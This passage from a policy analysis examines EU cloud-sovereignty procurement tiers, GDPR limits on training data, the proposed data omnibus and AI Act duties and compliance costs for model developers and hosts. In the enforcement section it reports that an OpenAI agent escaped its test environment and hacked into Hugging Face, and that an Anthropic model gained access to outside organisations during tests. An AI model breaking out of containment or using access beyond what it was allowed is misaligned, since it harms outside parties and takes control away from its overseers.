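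The levels do not cover hardware. Warso and Irion criticise this omission because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. However, European hosts run their models on Nvidia processors, so a strict hardware rule would leave ministries with almost no approved supplier for large models. The Commission's scale does include chips at SEAL-4, a grade that none of the winners reached.

Even without a hardware rule, hosts that use Nvidia chips could fail level 4. Programs usually run on these chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia owns and develops. An auditor who read the software condition literally would have to reject a host that relies on CUDA. Ministries would then have to use the exception for services that nobody can supply, or do without large models. Level 4 might therefore be available for file storage long before it is available for AI.

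The draft also encourages public bodies to use open-source software. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. That seems too strong, because member states would only have to "encourage" such use, and buyers could weigh function, security and cost. Open-weight models with permissive licences might benefit a little. But many of the strongest are Chinese, so a rule meant to increase Europe's independence could favour a Chinese model over a closed French one. The added-value points would favour the French model.

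### How large the public market is

Public demand could matter a great deal to European hosts because their market share is small. The European Commission estimates that European providers held 15% of the EU cloud market in 2022, down from 29% in 2017, and reports no growth since. Three foreign hyperscalers hold more than 70%.

Estimates of the protected share are rough. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, including defence, at about 1%. If that figure and the 70% for level 1 measure the same thing, about 29% is left for levels 2 and 3. Only part of this would be closed to American-owned providers. Shares of activities are also a poor guide to spending, since one tax office may use more computing than hundreds of libraries.

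The Commission's own contract is worth at most €180 million over six years. That is €30 million a year, or €7.5 million for each winning group if they share it equally. Language models are only one of the services it could pay for. If a tenth of the money went to them, each group would earn about €750,000 a year from models. That would pay for a few engineers and some machines, but not for training a leading model.

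Governments could also shrink the market for European hosts by supplying themselves. The draft would create a federation through which public bodies share their own data centres, charging no more than the cost of sharing. Private companies could not take part directly. A regional government with spare processors could run an open-weight model for its neighbours without a tender, so for some sensitive uses European hosts' main competitor might be a public body.

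The largest effect may come from private customers. The European Commission expects regulated industries to copy the public requirements, and the draft lets companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health carry out the same assessment. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the Commission could later make the assessment compulsory for some sectors. The Leipzig insurer is outside the listed sectors, but it could still consult the public register of approved services and ask its supplier for level 2. If many companies did so, an audit that a host bought for a few ministries would also help it sell to private companies, which would lower the audit's cost per customer.

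## GDPR limits on training data

Public buyers may soon award points for models developed in Europe, but a European company must first train one. Training takes trillions of words, mostly from the public web. Much of that text is about people, so the GDPR applies to it, as do copyright law and the AI Act's rules on training data. These limits apply to the developer, so they only indirectly affect a host that runs someone else's open-weight model.

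### Why web text needs a legal ground

The GDPR has no general exemption for information that is already public. Suppose that Anna Weber, the Leipzig insurer's customer, asked for advice about her injured back on a public web forum under her own name. A French developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, saves her post. Other software removes menus and duplicates and splits the text into tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts each next token well. The developer is processing Weber's personal data even if none of its staff ever reads the post.

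The developer therefore needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. It can't realistically get consent from everybody mentioned in billions of pages, and Weber has no contract with it. That leaves legitimate interest, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its interest.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how this ground applies to AI models, a question on which national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's answer, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), gives authorities a framework for judging individual cases but does not approve or ban any particular model.

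### The legitimate-interest test

The developer has to name an interest that is lawful, clearly described and present rather than speculative. The board gives building a conversational assistant as an example, so most language model developers should meet this requirement. A company that collected text in case it became useful later probably would not.

To pass the necessity test, the developer must show that using personal data serves its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. If it could build an equally good assistant without personal data, it may not use them. The amount of personal data also matters. The training data must show how people describe back pain, but they need not identify who has it. The developer can argue that a model with no knowledge of real people could not answer ordinary questions about politicians or authors. That argument justifies keeping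 some names, but hardly that of a private person with back pain.

**Balance.** The developer then weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. It considers the nature of the data, the scale of collection, the likely consequences, and whether Weber could reasonably expect this use. Her reasonable expectations depend on the forum's privacy settings, whether she has any relationship with the developer, and whether she knows her post is still online. A sentence in the developer's privacy policy does not settle what she could expect, and she has no reason to read the policy.

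If people's interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, skipping websites on sensitive subjects, and respecting robots.txt, a file that lists what a website's owner doesn't want crawlers to copy. A developer could also wait between collecting the text and training on it, so that people have time to object. Measures the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards.

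In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues welcomed the European Data Protection Board's explicit confirmation that legitimate interest can support AI development, but thought the board had gone only part of the way towards practical solutions. The main difficulty for a developer is that it has to make its assessment before training, but may not learn until years later, after spending the money, whether an authority accepts it. Newman (2026), in *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*, reports that an Irish commissioner said in April 2026 that the authority can review how model makers apply the balancing test.

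### Objections and deletion

Anyone whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest may object for reasons relating to their particular situation. The company must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If Weber objects before training, the developer can delete her post from the dataset. After training, an engineer cannot look up the post in the model and erase it. The developer can remove the post before training its next model, block answers about Weber, or try "unlearning" techniques, which aim to suppress particular information in a finished model. Retraining without the post is the most reliable remedy, but by far the most expensive.

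Weber can also demand deletion if the developer used her data unlawfully, but she probably doesn't know which companies copied the forum. The GDPR normally requires a company to inform people even when it gets their data from another source. An exception applies where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the board wants authorities to apply it strictly. The board also suggests that developers go further than the law requires by letting people opt out without giving a reason and report answers that reproduce their data.

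### Health and other sensitive data

Weber's post is harder to use because it is about her health. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The developer might rely on the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public. For this exception, the CJEU requires the person to have intended, by a clear action, to make the data accessible to everyone. Weber arguably did so by posting on an open forum, but she would not have if a friend had written about her back.

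In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU also held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them during collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item to which no exception applies. Any large collection of web pages contains such an item. On a literal reading, training on web text is therefore unlawful however carefully the developer balances interests. The EDPB quoted the ruling in its opinion but expressly did not analyse the issue. This is probably the weakest point in developers' legal position, but they have continued to train on web text.

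### When the model itself is personal data

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, can be personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it contains fragments of words and the statistical relations between them rather than records about people. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view later that year, saying that information about a person can remain "absorbed" in the parameters. Researchers have extracted training data from some models.

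Under the board's approach, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it, even accidentally, by asking the model questions. An authority has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model that imitates one person's voice can never be anonymous. For other models, the developer needs evidence of anonymity, such as tests in which attackers try to make the model repeat its training text or find out whether it was trained on a given document.

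An authority may expect less testing of a model that only a company's own employees can use than of one that anybody can download. This is a disadvantage for developers of open-weight models, including Mistral. A downloaded model may run without the kind of filter that OpenAI can put between its model and the public.

### What the customer risks

If an authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order the developer to delete part of the dataset. If deleting only part is impossible, it can order deletion of the whole dataset or of the model, provided that is proportionate. It may take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead. The Leipzig insurer would not pay the developer's fine, but it could lose access to the model if it used it through an API.

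If a model is not anonymous, a customer that runs it itself, like the hospital with its own server room, is also responsible for the personal data inside it. The EDPB expects such a customer to check, before using the model, where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check can be lighter where the risk to the people in the data is lower. The hospital is therefore fairly safe if it keeps a record of its checks, but not if it ignores a public ruling against its model. Italian customers have more reason to be careful, because an Italian law forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

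If the model is anonymous, the hospital's use of it is not unlawful just because the model was developed unlawfully. The hospital still needs a legal basis for processing the patient letters it enters.

A deletion order is a small risk for most customers. If an emergency change of supplier would cost the insurer €100,000, as assumed earlier, a 0.5% yearly chance of a deletion order gives an expected cost of €500 a year. The 0.5% is invented but probably too high. Almost every large model has the same legal weakness, so buying a European one would not remove it.

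### The case against OpenAI

The best-known case began with a fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It suspended the ban in April, after OpenAI agreed to cooperate. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month publicity campaign. The Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal ground for training before it started, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

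OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads all cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

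The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The court disagreed, holding that because the Garante had not yet made a final decision, it should have sent the whole file to Dublin. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. Press coverage mentioned no further appeal by December 2026.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the Rome court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for newly launched products. The concern is reasonable, because a company could launch from abroad, open a Dublin office once an authority starts investigating, and have the case begin again there. The court made no finding that OpenAI had done this on purpose.

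The Irish Data Protection Commission may now take up the Italian complaints, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). This may take a while. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes one person's complaint about OpenAI, which reached the Dutch authority in October 2023 and was settled nineteen months later.

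### Meta and the others

In June 2024, Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In April 2025, it announced that it would start in late May, and a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the training.

The court refused on 23 May 2025. After the brief examination usual in urgent cases, it accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest that outweighed the interests of its users. Meta intended to use only public posts by adults, had told users beforehand, and let them object or make their posts private. The court accepted that the posts would include sensitive data about other people, but held that the prohibition on processing such data would apply only once the person concerned asked for its removal. This is much more lenient than a literal reading of the 2023 CJEU ruling, and the CJEU has not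 yet decided whether the court's interpretation is correct.

The Irish authority has been more cautious. It made Meta and LinkedIn improve their notices, use less data and protect users under 18, but it has not found either company compliant, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into the use of public posts on X to train Grok, X's chatbot, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025).

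Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (March 2026) counted one fine, which no longer stands. The count leaves out Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, which Italy fined €5 million in 2025. Italy has also fined Character.AI, another American chatbot company, €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. No authority is known to have fined a European developer for training a language model on personal data, so if the GDPR has held European developers back, it has done so through caution and legal costs rather than fines.

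### Does the burden fall harder on Europeans?

On paper, the establishment test in Article 3(1) covers all of a European company's training, so the French developer needs a legal ground for a Canadian's blog post as well as for Weber's. Renting computers in Texas doesn't remove that requirement and can add another, since sending the dataset to an American cloud company is a transfer that the developer must justify separately.

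The targeting test in Article 3(2), which applies to companies with no EU establishment, is narrower. It is unclear whether the test covers copying web pages two years before the product goes on sale. OpenAI disputed the article's application before the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, but the court explicitly set aside the question of what connects processing to an offer.

A foreign developer can also train and launch a model at home, then deal with EU law when it enters the European market, as Google did with Bard. A French developer has to comply with the GDPR before it starts collecting training data.

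Fines are also harder to collect abroad. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American company with no EU office that collects photographs of faces from the web, about €95 million in total. That includes a €5.2 million French penalty for ignoring an earlier order. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that European law did not apply to it, and the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

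| Developer | Training that the GDPR covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| French company | All of it, wherever it takes place | CNIL leads |
| American company with a Dublin subsidiary | Probably all training for models it sells in the EU | The Irish authority leads |
| American company that sells in the EU without an office there | Training related to that offer, which is open to dispute | Any national authority |
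| Foreign laboratory that publishes weights and has no EU business | Probably none | Nobody, in practice |

The difference is smaller for the main American rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have EU subsidiaries, and they usually train one model for the whole world. If they sell it in Europe, they need a legal ground for training it, as a French competitor would. The one-stop shop gives them a reason to accept this, since a company without a recognised establishment may face parallel proceedings in several countries, according to ADVANT Nctm.

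Ireland's record of collecting fines makes the threat less frightening, however. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) cites noyb's figure that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies. Much of the shortfall is due to appeals, and a company that loses its appeal still has to pay. But a company the size of Meta can wait out years of litigation more easily than a start-up whose investors want certainty.

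The balancing test may favour American platforms more than the rules on territory do. Meta can notify every user, offer an objection form in the app and show that people knew about the training. A French developer that copies web pages has no relationship with Weber and no way to reach her. It depends on this copied data, for which the board's requirements are hardest to meet, while its largest competitors own social networks, search engines and video sites.

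Foreign laboratories with no EU business have the clearest legal advantage. A Chinese laboratory can train a model without regard to the GDPR and publish the weights. A European host can then sell the model from Paris, though the customer may have to check its origin. The GDPR's limits on training therefore burden European-developed models more than European-hosted ones, and may encourage European hosts to choose foreign models.

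### The data omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the data omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, partly to make AI training easier. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the proposal's main changes for AI.

A new Article 88 bis would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing and operating an AI system or model. Companies already do this, but the article would remove doubt about whether they may. They would still have to balance their interest against people's rights. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground.

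Another proposed change would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in a training set incidentally. A developer would not be allowed to collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any that it found. If deletion were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This would solve the problem of a single sensitive item in a billion pages. But a developer that publishes its weights gives the whole model to third parties and can't control what the model answers afterwards. Unless lawmakers clarify the wording, the exception could suit closed American models better than open European ones.

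The Commission had also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection bodies objected and the member states kept the existing definition. The member states instead proposed a new Article 25a. Under it, if the insurer replaced its customers' names with codes and gave the letters to a developer that could not identify anyone, the letters would not count as personal data for the developer. They would count again if the developer passed them to someone who could identify the customers. This could open new sources of European text, such as insurers' and hospitals' archives, although it is difficult to hide who a detailed letter is about.

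In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that Article 88 bis would automatically make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful, including the use of decades of old chats and posts. Max Schrems calls the result a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in the same text. noyb gives the right to object little weight as a safeguard because it would apply anyway. If the balancing test remains, as Cornelißen reports, use would not be automatically lawful. But an authority would find it harder to rule against ordinary AI training once the law had named it as a legitimate interest, so the test would probably favour developers more than it does now.

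Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany's reported objections concerned cookie rules, the protection of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training, which may be why noyb counts Germany among the supporters of Article 88 bis.

### Who would gain from easier rules

European developers have some reason to expect a larger benefit than foreign ones, because the GDPR covers all their training and any relief would apply to all of it. A clear legal ground would also remove a doubt that investors and cautious customers can raise. A foreign laboratory outside the GDPR's reach would gain nothing. The member states also want the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies, which might lead to further relief.

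Schrems argues instead that the change would mainly benefit the largest companies, because most European ones have neither comparable amounts of data nor the capital to compete. His argument is strong for data that companies hold about their own users, since Article 88 bis would give Google, Meta and X firmer permission to train on material that no French developer can obtain. For text on the open web, which everyone can copy, the relief would be more equal, and it would matter more to a small developer than to a company that already has a large legal department.

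Easier rules would probably give European developers more legal certainty without making them much more competitive. Authorities have rarely stopped anyone from training, so the amendment would mostly legalise what the leading developers already do. A French company would spend less on legal advice and might use more web text, but it would still have less computing power and fewer users than its American rivals. The provision on coded data could help it more if European insurers, hospitals and publishers were willing to share their archives with a local developer but not a foreign one, though the reported text would not require them to prefer the local developer.

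The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the member states can start only after that. A developer that begins training before the two sides agree has to apply the present test, including the unresolved rule on sensitive data.

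## What the AI Act requires, and what it costs

A French developer that has a legal ground for its training data must still comply with the AI Act before it sells its model in the EU. Companies that build products on the model have separate duties, which are heavy for products such as those that rank job applicants. A host that runs another developer's model unchanged has few duties under the Act, but its customers will ask for help with theirs.

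### Duties of every model developer

Article 53 sets out four duties for developers of general-purpose models. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

The developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The main authority is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation, which isn't public, describes the model's design and size, the training method and data, the test results, the computing power used and the energy consumed.

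Customers who build on the model get a separate set of documents. If a company in Lyon wants to use the model in software that ranks job applicants, the model's developer has to explain what the model can and can't do, which inputs it accepts and how to connect it, in enough detail for the company to meet its own legal duties.

**Copyright.** The developer needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy lawfully accessible web pages for data mining unless the rights holder has objected in a suitable form, such as a robots.txt file that disallows AI crawlers. The policy must therefore cover how the developer's crawler finds and obeys these objections. A recital of the Act extends this duty to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it copied the pages, to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training in a country with looser copyright rules. Lawyers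 may dispute how far a recital can extend the duty.

The last duty is to publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the AI Office. The summary lists the largest datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Publishers can use it to check whether a developer copied their sites. Competitors can read it too, so developers try to reveal as little as the template allows.

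Open-weight developers don't have to write either set of documentation if their licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and they publish its weights, architecture and usage information. A licence that excludes some users, as Meta's Llama 4 licence excludes companies based in the EU, probably doesn't qualify. Exempt developers still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

This relief saves the developer money but can create work for others. The Lyon company needs to know how the model behaves even if no one was required to document this, so it may have to test the model itself or pay its host to do so.

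### The systemic-risk threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The count is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training text as well as the main training run. A rough estimate for the main run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The 6 stands for two operations per parameter when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust that parameter. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, it needs 2.4 × 10^25 and exceeds the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a very large model can stay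 below the threshold.

Mid-sized companies can reach this threshold. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. If it manages 40% of that in practice, 10^25 operations take about 7 million processor-hours, which would cost about €14 million at an assumed €2 an hour. As chips improve, more developers will reach it unless the Commission raises the threshold, which the Act allows.

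Small European models are almost certainly below the threshold. A model with 25 billion parameters, about the size that fits comfortably on one H100, would have to be trained on about 67 trillion tokens to reach it. Mistral Small 3.2, which runs on a single H100, is therefore probably well below it. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether Mistral's largest models reach the threshold, because that depends on how many parameters they use per token and how much text Mistral trained them on. The Act requires developers to record their training computation for the authorities, but not to publish it.

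A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for a model above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must test the model by current methods, including attempts to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a copy of a Commission press release, systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt from these duties or from the documentation duties.

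### Duties that follow the sale

These duties depend on where a developer offers its model, not on where it trains or runs it.

| Case | Who has the model duties |
|---|---|
| French developer trains in Paris and sells in the EU | The French developer |
| French developer trains in Texas and sells in the EU | The French developer |
| American developer trains and runs its model in Virginia and sells to EU customers | The American developer, which also needs a representative in the EU |
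| French developer sells only to customers in Brazil | Nobody, under the AI Act |
| Paris host runs Alibaba's Qwen unchanged | Alibaba, which published the weights |

The third row shows an extra duty for developers outside the EU, who must appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. In the fourth row, the AI Act doesn't apply to the French developer's Brazilian business, although the GDPR would. The Act would apply if the developer published the weights on the open web, because Europeans could then download the model, and that probably counts as offering it in the EU.

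A European host gains the most from these rules when it resells other companies' models. Running Qwen in Paris does not make Scaleway its provider, because the model is still Alibaba's. A host that fine-tunes the model could become a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and few customers need that much.

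Foreign laboratories with no business in Europe may be able to ignore the Act's duties in practice, as they can with the GDPR. Otherwise the Act treats French and American sellers nearly alike, so its duties can't explain why one would outsell the other in the EU.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Article 53 does not specify how detailed a copyright policy or a test has to be. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, which only developers above the threshold need, calls for a general plan for managing risks and a report to the AI Office on each new model.

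Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models many European hosts run, were not on the first list.

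A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. But as the European Parliament's research service points out, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU officially recognises), and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for models. A signatory that follows the whole code can still be investigated, though the AI Office would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what the code recommends.

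A customer such as the Lyon company can ask a model supplier whether it has signed and, if so, expect the documents in a familiar form. For an open-weight model from a developer that hasn't signed, the company has to look for whatever the developer chose to publish.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to request documents from model developers, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). For these tests, EU rules allow the Commission to appoint outside experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code.

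Model developers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is therefore €15 million. The lower limit that the Act gives small companies for other infringements doesn't apply to them. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

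In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases that dialogue doesn't settle. Limited capacity may be one reason. Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The office still moved quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Developers above the threshold received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before August and reads the letters as a sign that it now expects finished documentation. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build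 on a model and don't get the information they need from its developer. The Lyon company can use the last of these to put pressure on a supplier without suing it.

*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP article in The Star, reports that the EU questioned more than 30 companies on several continents, mostly about safety and copyright. The Commission didn't name them. The office has 40 safety staff, little more than one per company, so it will have to choose which cases to pursue.

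The first hard cases involve American companies. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, asking among other things whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

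The Act may not apply to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and according to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exemption covers what happened. Their argument is strong if the agent ran on a model the company had never released, but weaker if customers could already use the model, because the duties to assess its risks and secure it would already have applied.

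As of 24 November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays reports that it had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, which affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups, some members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They point out that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they argue that strict enforcement would benefit European companies.

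That last claim is plausible for European hosts. If the Commission had a closed American model withdrawn, the Leipzig insurer would have to change supplier as suddenly as if the US government had cut off access. A host with several open-weight models could move customers to another one within days. European developers have less to gain, because a precedent set against OpenAI would also apply to Mistral if its models are above the threshold.

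### When a product counts as high-risk

The Lyon company faces the part of the Act that costs most per product. An AI system is high-risk by one of two routes. It may be a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or its use may appear in Annex III, which has eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as welfare benefits, credit and some insurance
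- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Nearly everything that companies do with language models falls outside this list. A system that summarises Anna Weber's letter about a car accident for the Leipzig insurer isn't high-risk. A system that sets the price of her health insurance would be, because the annex includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Ranking job applicants is also on the list, under employment. Software that only converts CVs to a common layout is probably exempt under the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but no exception covers a system that profiles people, as ranking applicants does.

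The provider of a high-risk system has to identify and reduce the system's risks, check the quality of any training data, write technical documentation, have the system keep logs, and make sure a person can oversee and override it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate and secure, run a quality management system, and monitor the product after the sale. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. An outside body may have to take part in the assessment of some biometric systems.

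The employer that uses the ranking software is a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, keep the logs, tell applicants about the system and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start. The Commission is testing a template for this assessment, and Uuk reports that it will accept comments until 15 January 2027.

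Under the omnibus, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The transparency rules took effect earlier. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, and providers of systems that generate text or images had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of products already on sale.

### What customers ask of their model supplier

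Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants therefore takes on all the duties of a provider, perhaps without knowing it.

The chatbot's original maker then has to help the new provider. The omnibus requires it to supply enough documentation for the new provider to check compliance, disclose known limitations and the ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. A maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many will write that into their terms, since they would lose only the few customers who wanted such a use.

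The Act requires the Lyon company and each supplier of a model or other component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the supplier will provide, so that the company can comply in full. The rewritten paragraph of the Act expressly names AI models. It exempts suppliers of free open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models, even if the weights are free. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

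In practice the Lyon company is likely to ask its supplier for several things:

1. Test results for the task, such as whether the model ranks the same CV differently under a German and a Turkish name.
2. A fixed version of the model, with notice well before any change.
3. Permission to run its own tests at a scale that an ordinary account would block.
4. Logs detailed enough to reconstruct a disputed ranking, which conflicts with the insurer's wish for a host that keeps none.
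5. A contact who will answer a regulator's questions.

A European host can do well on the second request. If the model behind a ranking tool changes, as when Scaleway replaced Devstral 2 with Qwen3.5, the change could count as a substantial modification and force the tool's provider to assess it again. The host of an open-weight model has a copy of the weights, so it can promise to keep one version running for years, on a dedicated machine if necessary. With a closed model, the developer decides when to retire a version.

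The first request is harder for a host. Scaleway can describe its own service, but only Alibaba knows how it trained Qwen, and under the open-weight exemption Alibaba may not have had to document this for customers. Alibaba is also unlikely to sign an agreement with a small company in Lyon that downloaded its model for free. It is unclear from Article 25 whether the host or the developer is the "third party that supplies" the model in this case. A cautious buyer would prefer a supplier that developed the model and will sign an agreement, which gives Mistral, OpenAI and Google an advantage over hosts of Chinese models for high-risk products.

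### A budget for a mid-sized developer

The omnibus's recitals describe the burden as "heavier than expected" but give no figure. The budget below uses invented numbers, so it shows which duties matter most rather than what a particular company pays.

The developer sells in the EU, has revenue of €60 million a year and releases one large model a year. An employee costs it €10,000 a month, including overheads. First-year costs include setting up procedures, and costs in later years include keeping them current. Amounts are in thousands of euros.

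| Duty | Assumed work in the first year | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | 4 person-months | 40 | 20 |
| Documentation for customers | 3 person-months | 30 | 20 |
| Copyright policy | 6 person-months, €30,000 for lawyers | 90 | 50 |
| Summary of training data | 2 person-months | 20 | 10 |
| Help for customers with high-risk products | 3 person-months | 30 | 30 |
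| *Below the threshold* | | *210* | *130* |
| Evaluations and attack tests | 24 person-months, €200,000 for outside testers | 440 | 440 |
| Risk plan and model reports | 12 person-months | 120 | 60 |
| Tracking and reporting incidents | 6 person-months | 60 | 60 |
| Security of model and machines | 18 person-months, €150,000 for equipment | 330 | 170 |
| *Above the threshold* | | *1,160* | *860* |
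| The developer's own high-risk product | 39 person-months | 390 | 180 |
| *Everything* | | *1,550* | *1,040* |

Below the threshold, the developer spends 0.35% of its revenue on compliance in the first year and about 0.2% in later years. Above it, the share is 1.9% in the first year and 1.4% in later years. Selling one high-risk product, such as a ranking tool, would bring the later share to 1.7%. Customers already pay a 10% surcharge to keep their requests in one region, so a developer could pass on all of these costs without raising its prices much. A company with a tenth of the revenue would find the same fixed costs far harder to afford.

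The table probably overstates the extra cost. A serious developer would test its models and protect its weights even if the law didn't require it, because customers demand it and theft would be very damaging. If a developer above the threshold would have done half of the Article 55 work anyway, the Act costs it about €495,000 a year, or 0.8% of revenue.

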